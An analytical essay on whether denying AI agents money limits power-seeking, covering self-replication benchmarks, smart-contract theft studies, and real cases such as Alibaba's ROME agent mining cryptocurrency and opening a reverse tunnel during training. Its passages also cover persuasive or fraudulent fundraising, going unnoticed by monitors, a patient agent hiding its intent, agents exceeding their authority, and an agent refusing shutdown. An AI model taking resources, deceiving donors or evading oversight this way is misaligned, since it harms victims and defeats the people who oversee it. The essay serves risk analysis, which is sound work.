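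This gap might close suddenly. An agent that can do the work but can't open an account needs only one person to lend it theirs, and a share of the earnings would give someone a good reason to. *q* for a few thousand dollars could then rise a great deal without any improvement in the model. The person would know about the arrangement, but might not know or care what the agent planned to do with its share.

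Qu and colleagues point out that few tests measure both what an agent earns and what it costs to run, which also makes it hard to judge whether agents can support themselves. An agent that completes a $200 project after spending $300 on failed attempts has shown skill but lost $100. The balance between earnings and costs is changing quickly as models get cheaper. The vending tests now report both figures, and GPT-6 Sol achieved 93% of GPT-6 Astra's score for about an eighth of the cost.

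### Persuading people to give

Persuasion is the route sceptics mention most often, and AI systems are now better at it than most people, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional fundraisers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After a text conversation with the AI or a fundraiser, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. A control group had an unrelated conversation.

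Compared with the control group, the AI raised average donations by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence. With 2,888 participants, a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The typical conversation lasted about ten minutes. The researchers had told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation would achieve, a tactic that isn't obviously manipulative.

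About four and a half months later, the researchers asked participants to make a new donation decision and found no remaining effect from either the AI or the fundraisers. This would matter to a charity that wanted regular supporters, but an agent that needed a single payment could spend the money long before the donor lost interest.

A second paper found that AI also had an advantage, though a smaller one, in short written appeals. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed people social media posts for six cancer charities and let them divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote some of the posts. Students trained in behavioural science wrote the others in the first experiment, and paid members of the public wrote them in the second. The AI's posts raised more in both experiments, which had 658 and 642 participants,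 though the differences were small in absolute terms.

Both experiments used small amounts of real money. At 21.3 pence per conversation, an agent would need about 4,700 conversations to raise an extra £1,000. It could hold many at once, so the time might not matter, but it would have to find 4,700 people willing to chat for ten minutes without being paid to take part in a study. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions would be hard to reproduce, and that identity checks on websites may prevent a persuasive AI from reaching its intended targets.

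The donors were also giving to a famous charity, and might have given much less to an unknown AI system raising money to rent servers. An agent could lie about where the money was going, and Hackenburg and colleagues' related experiments on political opinions give some reason to think this would work. Participants mostly couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and the two were about equally persuasive. But a false charity appeal is fraud, and anyone who discovers it could report the agent.

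The AI's advantage in those political experiments seems to come from how much it can write. It beat elite debaters by 4.6 percentage points, but when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Relying on volume is a modest disadvantage for an agent trying to avoid detection, because very long replies that arrive in less than a second are obviously not written by a person.

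An agent that needed a large sum would probably try to persuade one rich person, or the employee who manages its own company's money, rather than collect small amounts from many people. Experiments with £1 bonuses provide little evidence about how well this would work. For large payments, *q* might be lower because people think harder about them, or higher because the agent has months to build trust. An assistant that already talks to a company's finance director every day has an opportunity that a stranger on the internet lacks. If it persuades the director to give it a bigger budget, the increase looks exactly like a grant.

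### Acquiring computing power and accounts

An agent might skip money and try to get computing power directly. *RepliBench*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tests the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet without permission. These include getting hold of its own model files, finding money or computing power, setting up copies and keeping them running. The tests use simulated versions of services such as payment companies and cloud providers where possible.

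Its first tests covered seven leading models. They were good at using cloud providers' websites and making cryptocurrency transactions, and they had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. But all of them failed to get past the kind of identity check that banks require. The institute concluded that the models would have great difficulty using the ordinary financial system without human help, though it expected better image generators to make the check easier to get past.

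The best model had a better than even chance of success on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but success meant succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model needs only a 7% chance on each to have an even chance over ten. Counting ten attempts is a sensible way to test whether a task is possible at all, but it is much too generous for estimating *q*, because an agent that tries to fool a bank ten times gives the bank ten chances to notice.

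Scores then rose quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of the 20 sets of tasks over time. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. The strongest models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at setting up copies and keeping control of them. More capable models have appeared since, so today's systems would probably score higher.

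On this evidence, lack of money isn't the main thing that stops an agent from copying itself, which supports the sceptics. If an agent can already get computing power but can't keep its copies running, a grant helps with the easiest part, and *d* may be small. But the tasks are simplified, and the institute says that success on them doesn't guarantee success in the real world, where an agent would have to complete several steps in a row undetected. Four steps that each have an 80% chance of going undetected would give it a 41% chance overall. A grant that let it skip one of them would raise that to 51%.

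Some failures came from reluctance rather than inability. Models sometimes noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, or ignored parts of a task that seemed unethical. In Andon Labs' real businesses, Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false date of birth on a form, while Gemini 4 Neon twice made one up. A misaligned agent as capable as Fable might not refuse. Tests of well-behaved models can therefore underestimate *q* for misaligned agents, although simplified tasks push the estimate up.

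### Stealing

An agent that steals doesn't need customers or donors, and if it steals cryptocurrency, it may not need a bank account either. A 2025 Anthropic study tested how much AI agents could steal from smart contracts, the programs that hold money on a blockchain. Flaws in these programs can let an attacker take the money directly, so researchers can copy a contract into a closed simulation, let an agent attack it, and measure the result in dollars. In a real attack in November 2025, an attacker stole more than $120 million from users of one cryptocurrency exchange service by exploiting an error in how it rounded numbers.

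The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows leading AI models racking up millions* reports that AI models carried out simulated thefts worth up to $4.6 million from 405 contracts whose flaws thieves had already exploited between 2020 and 2025. The researchers also had agents examine 2,849 newer contracts with no known flaws, and the agents found two. Exploiting them would have brought in $3,694, while running GPT-5 on all 2,849 contracts cost about $3,476.

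The $218 profit is small, but it depends heavily on the price of running the model. At half that price, the profit would have been about nine times as large. Better models should also find more flaws, although contract owners can use the same models to find and fix them first.

This cost is a problem for the simple version of the sceptics' argument, because an agent that has to pay for its own computing power needs roughly $3,500 before it can steal $3,700. A small grant could make a larger theft possible for such an agent, so *d* for the small grant should include some of the benefit of the larger sum. An agent that runs at its developer's expense doesn't need the money first, as long as the developer doesn't notice what it is computing.

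A more recent test suggests that agents have become much better at breaking into protected systems, though it did not involve stealing money. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a simulated company network that took specialists five months to build. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. The institute had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

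An agent with this ability might find plenty of money to steal. But Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* notes that nobody was monitoring the network or responding to the attack. A technical error also gave the models more initial access than the designers intended, and the developers had removed the safeguards that public versions have. The result is strong evidence that the model can break into a network that nobody is actively defending, but much weaker evidence that it could take money from a company and keep it, because accountants would presumably notice the missing money even if security staff had missed the intruder.

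### The chance of going unnoticed

Nearly all these tests measure whether an agent could get money if nobody interfered. If *a* is the chance that it would succeed, and *u* is the chance that nobody notices when it does, then *q* is *a* × *u*. In the next table, *a* is 95%, *d* is 10 points, and only *u* varies.

| Chance of going unnoticed | *q* | What the grant adds |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 1 point |
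| 50% | 48% | 5 points |
| 10% | 10% | 9 points |

An agent with excellent test scores can therefore still have a low *q*. Getting better at earning or stealing could raise *a* only from 95% to 100%, while secrecy could change the value of the grant ninefold.

It also matters who notices. The victim of a theft may see that money is missing but never connect it with an AI system, so the agent can continue. A donor who gave willingly may never complain. The agent's developer is much better placed to notice, because it can often record everything the agent does, but records help only if someone reads them in time. Bottleneck Labs saved every message and action, along with the agents' written reasoning, yet it stopped Qwen 3.8 only after strangers complained.

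So far, there is little sign that models seek money or computing power without being told to. The UK AI Security Institute says it has no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves. This suggests a lower *s*, the chance that an agent seeks power at all, but it doesn't lower *q*, which applies to an agent that has already decided to try.

Developers can change *u* more easily than they can change an agent's abilities. Watching an agent closely makes it harder for the agent to get money unnoticed, so more of any grant is money it couldn't have obtained alone. A capable agent that is hardly watched may find the money anyway, so withholding money is most useful to developers who would notice the agent trying to get it.

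## What agents have done with real money

Tests can show whether an agent can get money. Cases where agents held or obtained real money are also evidence about *s*, the chance that an agent seeks power at all, because they show what agents did when they had the opportunity. Cases where an agent wasted a grant provide little evidence of power-seeking, and the more informative cases, where an agent took resources nobody offered it, are much rarer.

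### A bot with a Bitcoin grant

The AI agent best known for its wealth is Truth Terminal, a bot that posts jokes and musings on the social network X. Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, released it in spring 2024, according to Burt Helm of The Information. That summer the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen began chatting with the bot. On 9 July he sent about $50,000 in Bitcoin to a wallet address it had posted, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*. Index.vn's *AI bot that posts unusual content receives $50,000 in Bitcoin* reports that the bot first asked about buying a luxury yacht, and Ayrey had to explain that $50,000 wouldn't be enough.

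In October an anonymous user created GOAT, a memecoin (a cryptocurrency based on a joke) inspired by the bot's posts, and sent some to the bot's wallet. Another user encouraged the bot to discuss the coin. It did, and traders rushed to buy. IQ.wiki puts the total value of all GOAT coins at more than $400 million at a time when the bot's holdings were worth about $832,000, or 0.2% as much. The popular version of the story uses the total value to describe the rally the bot set off, and wrongly says the bot created the coin. Index.vn reports that the wallet later reached $40 million, though selling a large holding of memecoins at once would have driven the price down.

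People also had more control over the bot than the story suggests. Ayrey posted that he managed the bot's wallet and would transfer it to a legal entity, according to IQ.wiki. He would therefore have had to make any purchase the bot asked for, such as a yacht. Protos reports that he admitted the bot was only semi-autonomous and often relied on human discretion.

The case still gives some support to sceptics about budgets, because the bot asked a rich man, Andreessen, for money and got $50,000. But Andreessen had approached the bot first, and Helm describes the gift as an apparent attempt to help fund Ayrey's project. Everything also happened in public, so the case reveals little about *q*, the chance that an agent could get money unnoticed.

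The $50,000 grant may have mattered less than the wallet, because much of the later gain came from coins that a stranger sent, which an empty wallet could also have received. The grant probably helped mainly by drawing attention to the bot. A spending limit would not have restricted income from coins that others sent.

### Shops run by Claude

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic gave the agent, nicknamed Claudius, a starting balance and told it to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, nearly all of whom worked for Anthropic. It had little contact with the wider economy. Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner, secretly acted as the wholesaler, and the agent's email tool couldn't send real emails.

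Claudius lost money, largely by charging too little. Employees talked it into discounts, and it gave some goods away. Its worst loss came from buying a lot of metal cubes and offering them for less than it had paid. When someone offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind, missing a chance to profit on a product that sold online for $15.

For a time Claudius also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It couldn't have gained anything from this, though an agent trying to divert the shop's takings would also redirect customers' payments.

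A second report, also called *Project Vend* (2025), covers newer models with better tools, selling in San Francisco, New York and London. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The agent still could not pay for anything itself, because Anthropic wanted it to check with a person before every purchase.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second AI agent meant to impose some discipline. The manager approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Anthropic attributes this to both agents running on the same model and sharing many of its blind spots. The same problem could arise wherever one AI system approves another's spending.

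The agents exceeded their authority in small ways. Both were ready to fix the price of $260 worth of onions in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered an employee a job as a security guard for $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire and the wage was well below California's minimum. In both cases, colleagues who could see the conversation stepped in. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock when Anthropic let them test it in their newsroom.

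### A shop with $100,000

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by a Claude-based agent called Luna. The lab put $100,000 in an account, gave Luna a debit card and told it to build a profitable business, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Luna advertised jobs and held about 20 interviews. When an applicant mentioned that Luna's camera was off, Luna said that it was an AI and had no face.

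So an agent with a budget can get people to work for it without pretending to be human. But according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), Andon Labs, not Luna, legally employs the staff. The lab also guarantees their pay and owns the shop through a company called Vendings and Stuff. An automatic system alerts the lab if Luna breaks its instructions.

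Luna had $61,186 left after five months, according to The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US*. At that rate, the money would run out in about eight more months, while the lease runs for three years. Revenue was about $20,000, roughly what Andon Labs paid Anthropic for the AI alone, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Rent for the five months was another $37,500. The shop was therefore far from the break-even point at which an agent could pay for its own operation.

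Luna's failures look like Claudius's. It did try to make money, charging $48 for a book that normally costs $25, but it approved every request for time off, even when this left nobody to open the shop. When a worker asked for a small advance on her wages, Luna offered to send it through Venmo, although it had no Venmo account. According to etailment, the lab also had to intervene several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law.

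In *On Running a Real Business*, a post from the shop's second week, Luna responded to a suggestion that it mine Bitcoin and run the shop as a hobby. It said that a real business taught it things that pure computation couldn't. An agent with hidden financial ambitions could have written the same thing, but nothing Luna has done with its money so far suggests that it has such ambitions.

Andon Labs has seen similar mistakes elsewhere. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agent running its café ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes another agent, Vendo, which took orders from about 25 journalists at Fortune. Vendo recorded some items as bought when they weren't, then ordered everything in a rush the night before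 the event. It also refused when a journalist asked it to terminate itself and hand control to a human. That could be a sign of power-seeking, but the journalists were trying to break the system, and Vendo had also rejected a forged letter claiming official approval. An agent running a shop shouldn't let just any customer shut it down, so the request would be a better test of power-seeking if it came from Andon Labs.

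In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents also bought and sold employees' belongings for them, closing real deals without asking anyone to approve the terms. Anthropic called this a pilot with a self-selected group of its own employees, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026). It is some evidence that agents can trade in a friendly market. However, people who volunteer to trade with colleagues are unlikely to swindle them, and an agent bargaining over personal belongings has few ways to gain power.

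### Mistakes and income in cryptocurrency

Agents with cryptocurrency wallets have lost larger sums much faster. Marino and Juels describe an agent called Lobstar Wilde that tried to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. Another agent, AIxbt, sent $100,000 to an attacker who had inserted commands into its input. A bank might have questioned either payment or tried to reverse it.

Neither agent kept the money, so these cases don't show whether an agent would take money for itself. But an attacker who can make an agent send $100,000 could also be an AI agent, so a misaligned agent without a budget might get one by tricking another agent that has a wallet. Each large wallet that an agent controls could therefore raise *q* for other agents, even if the agent that holds it is well behaved.

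Honest income has been much smaller. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. After running costs of $24 a day, the figure discussed earlier, it would have kept about $32. With a leading model at $104 a day, it would have lost more than $500. The case shows that an agent can earn a little money, but it doesn't show that an agent would choose to, because somebody had to set it to this work.

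### Mining cryptocurrency during training

The clearest case of an agent taking resources comes from researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how they trained an agent called ROME by reinforcement learning, in which a system repeatedly attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. ROME could run code and use software tools, and the researchers meant to confine it to a sandbox, a closed test environment.

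Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of violations coming from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach the company's internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn coins. The researchers first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred across training runs, so the researchers compared the alert times with their own records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code, and they found in the logs that the agent had started the actions that produced it.

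In one instance, the agent opened a connection from a cloud server to an outside computer that could let someone bypass the firewall's checks on incoming traffic. It also used some of the processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. None of its tasks required either action. In response, the researchers collected examples of unsafe behaviour and trained the agent to avoid it.

This case partly supports the sceptics, because the agent had no budget and found a possible source of money anyway. But it had been given computing power, which it used to mine cryptocurrency. Withholding money from an agent doesn't keep it away from money if it still has powerful processors and an internet connection. The case also supports the view that looking for money makes an agent easier to detect, since the firewall caught the traffic. However, the firewall was part of a general security system, and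 the people training the agent initially blamed something else for the alarm.

Whether the agent wanted money is much less clear. *Let It Flow* calls the behaviour an instrumental side effect of training, which suggests that mining was a means to some goal. But the same passage says the tasks didn't require mining, and it's hard to see how using up processors meant for training would have helped the agent earn a reward. The agent may have learned about mining from its training data and tried it much as it tried other commands. *Let It Flow* doesn't say how much was mined or identify a wallet, so there is no sign that the agent could have spent the coins, let alone that it planned to. Evidence of a plan would include sending the coins somewhere the agent could access them, buying something with them, or hiding the traffic once the alarms began.

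### Agents in customers' bank accounts

On 22 October 2026, Axios reported that major US banks had found outside AI agents operating in customers' accounts. In many cases, customers had agreed to this by giving an agent their username and password, which usually breaks the bank's rules. Axios reporter Madison Mills said in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that Axios had also found what looked like agents taking actions that customers hadn't authorised.

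The known examples are fairly mild. One agent phoned a bank to complain without asking the account holder first. Mills said the agents weren't hacking into or emptying accounts. The money legally remained the customer's, and no confirmed report shows a customer losing any, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. A banking source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block transactions by agents using customers' logins.

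Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* plausibly suggests that the agents treated the unauthorised actions as necessary steps in tasks their users had set. In its hypothetical example, a user tells an agent to buy something with a card that has no credit left, and the agent moves money from the user's bank account to cover the purchase. The agent would be acting without permission, but for the user's purpose. Jake Williams, a security analyst, told Scripps News that even a "rogue" agent may only be doing its assigned task in a way that nobody anticipated.

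The fact that these agents were working on an assigned task is only partly reassuring, because Carlsmith's electrical-grid system also seeks power for its assigned task when it hacks extra computers to plan the supply better. An agent that treats a lack of funds as an obstacle to get around shows, on a tiny scale, the behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts. But there is no sign in the bank cases that agents kept control of the money for later or used it for anything except the user's task.

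The evidence is also thin. Axios reported that agents exceeded their instructions, but Reuters separately confirmed only that banks were blocking agents, as IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* points out. Axios relied on unnamed people at the banks, who can see what an agent does in an account but often can't see what its user told it to do. An agent that makes a surprising transfer might therefore be acting on its own or following an ordinary request. Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms.

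AI agents may rarely try to access brokerage accounts. Charles Schwab blocks "tens and twenties" of attempts each week by major agents, including Muse, according to IBTimes UK. Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps after report claims unvetted AI agents* reports that Schwab's chief executive called this "not many" and suggested that people weren't using agents that way in their financial lives. But Schwab can count only the agents it recognises, and an agent that logs in with the right password can look much like its user.

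Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. That took about a month and a half. Some account holders may not have let the agent buy things, so the figure is only an upper limit on how many Muse users there have trusted it with money. OpenAI's Dots became available to ChatGPT Plus subscribers only in December, and a count of its subscribers would also give only an upper limit.

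### What explains the behaviour

The table compares the main cases by where the money came from.

| Case | Money | Source | Who controlled it | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | $50,000, then memecoins | Gifts, the first after the bot's appeals | Its developer | Human enthusiasm |
| Project Vend | A starting balance | Granted | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Error and eagerness to please |
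| Andon Market | $100,000 | Granted | Luna day to day, with Andon Labs as owner | Error and eagerness to please |
| Lobstar Wilde | $450,000 sent | Already in its wallet | The agent, until it sent the money | Error |
| AIxbt | $100,000 sent | Already in its wallet | The agent, until it sent the money | An attack |
| Blogging agent | $200 a week | Earned | Unclear | Following instructions |
| Alibaba's agent | Unknown | Taken, by diverting computing power | Unclear | Unclear |
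| Agents in bank accounts | Unknown | Customers' own funds | Customers and banks | Mostly following instructions, sometimes too freely |

None of these cases clearly shows an agent wanting money for its own ends. Alibaba's comes closest, and is the only one in which an agent took a resource that nobody had offered it for that purpose. Among the agents given budgets, the most common fault was giving away money they had been told to make, as Claudius and Luna did. This counts against the idea that access to money by itself makes current agents try to accumulate it. It doesn't rule out that a grant would help an agent that already wanted power, because none of these agents appears to have wanted power.

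Generosity may not last, because it probably came from training models to be helpful assistants. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told TIME that developers are increasingly training models to pursue goals more ruthlessly, according to The Indian Express. He has also pointed to tests in which more ruthless models made more money. A company that wants a profitable shop therefore has a reason to choose an agent with less of the generosity that made Luna harmless.

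No agent in the table bought computing power for itself, one of the purchases that would worry people most. Budgets may also have been irrelevant to the most serious incidents of the year. Reuters reported in December that agents belonging to Anthropic and OpenAI had got out of test environments and into other systems without needing any money.

### How publicity distorts the record

These cases aren't a random sample, because Andon Labs wants people to notice its experiments. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes the lab's San Francisco shop as having no clear purpose except to market the lab. Barmann admits that his own coverage serves that purpose.

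Publicity can also make agents look more independent than they are. TIME broke the story of Luna dismissing a worker under the headline *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*. But according to the shop's logs, which TIME also reported, Luna first recommended a formal warning. It recommended dismissal only after a lab employee asked it to consider whether the worker was the right fit, which Petersson admitted was a leading question. People at the lab then reviewed the decision and carried it out.

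Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, said on an earnings call that banks don't want rogue agents and that "there could be thousands of them", according to Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools*. He was describing a worry and gave no count. The headline of TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts* is far more alarming than its text supports, since the article notes that the reports don't establish any losses.

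The public record is also biased in the other direction. Journalists hear about an agent that orders 120 eggs because the mistake is funny and the staff are happy to talk. They are less likely to hear about an agent that paid for the wrong things when the company has reason to keep this private. Alibaba's researchers chose to publish what their agent did, but other developers may have seen something similar without saying so. An agent that obtained money and hid it successfully wouldn't appear in the record at all. So the record probably exaggerates how independent and how foolish agents are, while missing some of the cases most relevant to this dispute.

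### Why the absence of catastrophe is weak evidence

Millions of people now use agents, some of which can spend money, and no catastrophe has followed. This doesn't favour the sceptics, because the risk from an agent is *s* × *c*, and *c* is close to zero for today's shopping agents. An agent that loses money on greeting cards and candles isn't capable of seizing power. If *c* is zero, there will be no catastrophes whether *s* is 0.1% or 100%, so their absence can't help anyone choose between those values.

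Smaller misdeeds are more informative, because an agent can steal $20 without being able to take over the world. A long record without such thefts would be evidence that *s* is low for current agents. Its strength would depend on how many thefts people would notice. Suppose that nobody has caught any of 10 million agents taking money for itself, and that people would notice only 1 theft in 100. If 300 agents had each stolen once, there would still be about a 5% chance that all the thefts went unnoticed (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). The clean record would therefore be reasonable evidence against more than about 300 thefts, or 3 in every 100,000 agents, but not against a few dozen.

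Even that conclusion might not hold for stronger agents. They will have different training, may pursue goals more single-mindedly, and will be better at telling when someone is watching. A weak agent that wanted power might clumsily grab $20 and get caught, while a stronger one might wait, keeping a clean record until it could take much larger sums.

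## Whether each permission makes the next more likely: evidence from products, banks and law

A clean record helps a patient agent only if people respond to it by trusting the agent with more money. Many people who worry about small budgets accept that a $200 card is nearly harmless. Their main worry is that each permission makes the next more likely, until agents control sums that could matter.

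In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the law professor Eugene Volokh (2003) defines a slippery slope as any case in which decision A, which someone may like, materially raises the probability that other people will later make decision B, which that person opposes. Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, also require only that the first step make the second more likely, not inevitable. Here, A is a small permission to spend and B is a much larger one. Defined this way, the claim can be tested against evidence, but showing that B followed A isn't enough, since B might have happened anyway.

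Suppose A adds *m* to the risk of catastrophe directly, B would add *M*, and granting A raises the chance of B from *p*₀ to *p*₁. Then A adds a total of

*m* + (*p*₁ − *p*₀)*M*

Suppose that giving an AI agent a $200 card directly adds 0.00001 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, and that giving agents control of company treasuries would add 0.1 points. If the card raises the chance that agents later get that control from 50% to 51%, it adds another 0.001 points, a hundred times its direct effect. If the chance stays at 50%, the card adds only the original 0.00001 points.

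### How one permission could lead to another

Volokh considers whether registering guns could lead to confiscating them. He lists six ways this might happen and finds only two fairly plausible, so anyone who warns of a slippery slope needs to explain how the first step would make the next more likely. Four of the mechanisms he describes could apply to giving AI agents money.

Granting one permission may make the next cheaper to grant. Volokh imagines a vote on street cameras in which 20% of people want no cameras, 20% want ordinary ones, and 60% want cameras with face recognition. Of those who want either kind, 30% think cameras cost too much. A proposal for face recognition would get 42% of the vote and fail, while ordinary cameras would get 56% and pass. But once the city has paid for the cameras, all 60% will vote to add face recognition, although nobody has changed their mind about surveillance.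 Payments could work the same way. A company that lets an agent make $20 purchases must first connect it to shops, check identities and find a way to settle disputes. After that, letting it spend $2,000 without asking may require little more than changing a setting.

Permissions may also change people's attitudes. Volokh argues that people who lack the time to judge a policy often take its existence as a sign that it is sensible, especially if the subject is complicated and they have no strong opinion. Both conditions seem to hold for agents' payments. People may also forget why a permission was considered safe. Muse's purchases seem safe largely because the user approves each one, but in a few years users may remember only that agents buy things and that it usually goes well.

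Some steps are too small for anyone to bother opposing, but they add up. If a company raises a $200 spending limit by 25% at a time, the 18th increase takes it past $10,000. Volokh adds that journalists would rather cover a new policy than the sixth extension of an old one. OpenAI's December change to how often Dots ask for permission is about the size of step he has in mind.

Finally, a permission can create a group that wants more of it. In Volokh's example, a country that legalises marijuana but bans advertising for it creates an industry with a reason to lobby against the ban. The companies that sell agents have a similar interest, and so do many of their users. According to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026), US current accounts pay about 0.1% on average, while alternatives pay between 3.3% and 5%. A household with $10,000 in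 such an account could gain between $320 and $490 a year by letting an agent move it. But agents could also cost banks $47 billion a year, by one estimate, which gives banks a reason to organise against them.

### Payment permissions since 2024

| Date | Permission | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Truth Terminal receives Bitcoin in a wallet | Its developer manages the wallet |
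| April 2025 | Mastercard and Visa announce card payments by agents | Users set limits |
| September 2025 | Google announces a payment protocol for agents | Users sign for a particular basket, or sign instructions in advance |
| September 2025 | OpenAI lets people buy from shops inside ChatGPT | Users confirm every purchase |
| June 2026 | Visa and OpenAI announce plans for capped spending | Users set limits once |
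| September 2026 | Meta launches Muse | Users approve every purchase |
| November 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet | Users confirm every purchase |
| December 2026 | OpenAI says Dots ask less often for permission already given | Dots still check before important actions |

Agents can do more with money than they could in 2024, but their permissions haven't consistently expanded from small to large. Some agents had cryptocurrency wallets well before ordinary consumers could buy groceries through Muse. Google's protocol supported pre-signed instructions a year before Meta launched an agent that had to ask every time. OpenAI required confirmation for each purchase in September 2025 and still required it for ChatGPT Wallet 14 months later.

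The best evidence that each permission makes the next more likely is OpenAI's plan to let ChatGPT Wallet users delegate routine purchases. Permissions may not widen step by step, however, because a user who must confirm a $10 purchase in one place may have given the agent much wider access through stored passwords.

### Argentina's automated companies

On 29 May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Argentina's Congress a bill to replace the country's 1972 companies law. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026) describes a new category of company that AI would operate. Milei wrote in the Financial Times that such a company could run without human employees.

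iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* explains that under the bill, the company, not the AI system, would hold the rights, debts and assets. An agent might therefore control money without owning any. The bill is more modest than Cowen and Pearson's summary, in which AI agents could own, manage and bear responsibility for their own corporations.

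Accounts of the original bill conflict on how much control an AI agent would have. According to iProfesional, researchers at the University of Buenos Aires said the bill allowed boards made up of AI agents. But a July Reuters analysis published by CNA, *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*, reported that an automated company would need a human administrator and would be liable for damage its AI caused.

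Harari asked how anyone could punish an AI, and objected that AI-run corporations could become experts in legal loopholes. The bill also met objections about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). The governing party revived the committee debate on 11 August (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*). That month its leader in the Senate, Patricia Bullrich, said the party would change the bill to require humans who could be held responsible. In October the minister behind the bill, Federico Sturzenegger, said Congress had reached a consensus on human supervision and autonomous operation (La Nación, 2026, *Para Sturzenegger, la Argentina "tiene una oportunidad de ponerse delante del mundo"*). The bill was still in the Senate that month.

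The change partly addresses Harari's concern, because a court could punish the supervisor. But a supervisor who signed for hundreds of companies would formally meet the requirement while controlling very little.

So far, the Argentine case is evidence against a slippery slope, since a large and conspicuous proposal met resistance and shrank. But Volokh's account of small steps would predict the same result. If the narrower version passes, a later government could remove the human supervisor with a short amendment, and companies might be asking for it by then. One Argentine lawyer told Reuters that she had received more than a dozen inquiries from entrepreneurs, although the government said in July that no companies or investments were yet connected to the bill.

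Other governments have moved in the opposite direction or not at all. The European Parliament suggested "electronic personhood" for robots in 2017, but the EU's later AI Act created no such status. Cowen and Pearson mention a few US states whose legislators have introduced bills to bar AI from legal personhood. Idaho has had such a law since 2022 and Utah since 2024.

These laws would stop an agent from owning money in its own name, but not from spending a user's money or holding the key to a wallet. They might also make smaller permissions easier to grant. Volokh points out that people will accept a modest step more readily if something firmly blocks the further step they fear. His main example is a constitutional right, though, and legislators can repeal an ordinary statute much more easily.

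### Banks that pulled back

American banks provide the clearest evidence against the idea that each permission makes the next more likely. Between 13 and 20 October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup each said they don't let outside agents log in to customers' accounts and act there. JPMorgan and Citigroup let approved services read customers' data but not move money. IBTimes UK reports that Schwab is building a similar connection that would let agents check balances and do research but not make transactions.

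The banks acted even though there was no confirmed report of a customer losing money. They have also insisted for some time on a distinction between letting apps read account data and letting them move money. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan's Clampdown on Data Puts Silicon Valley Apps on Alert* describes a 2019 dispute over apps that logged in with customers' passwords. One of them, Cushion, used a chatbot to dispute bank fees and had won its users almost $1 million in refunds. A large bank threatened to block it and urged it to use an approved gateway. Seven years later, apps can routinely read account data through such gateways, but these banks still refuse to let outside agents move money.

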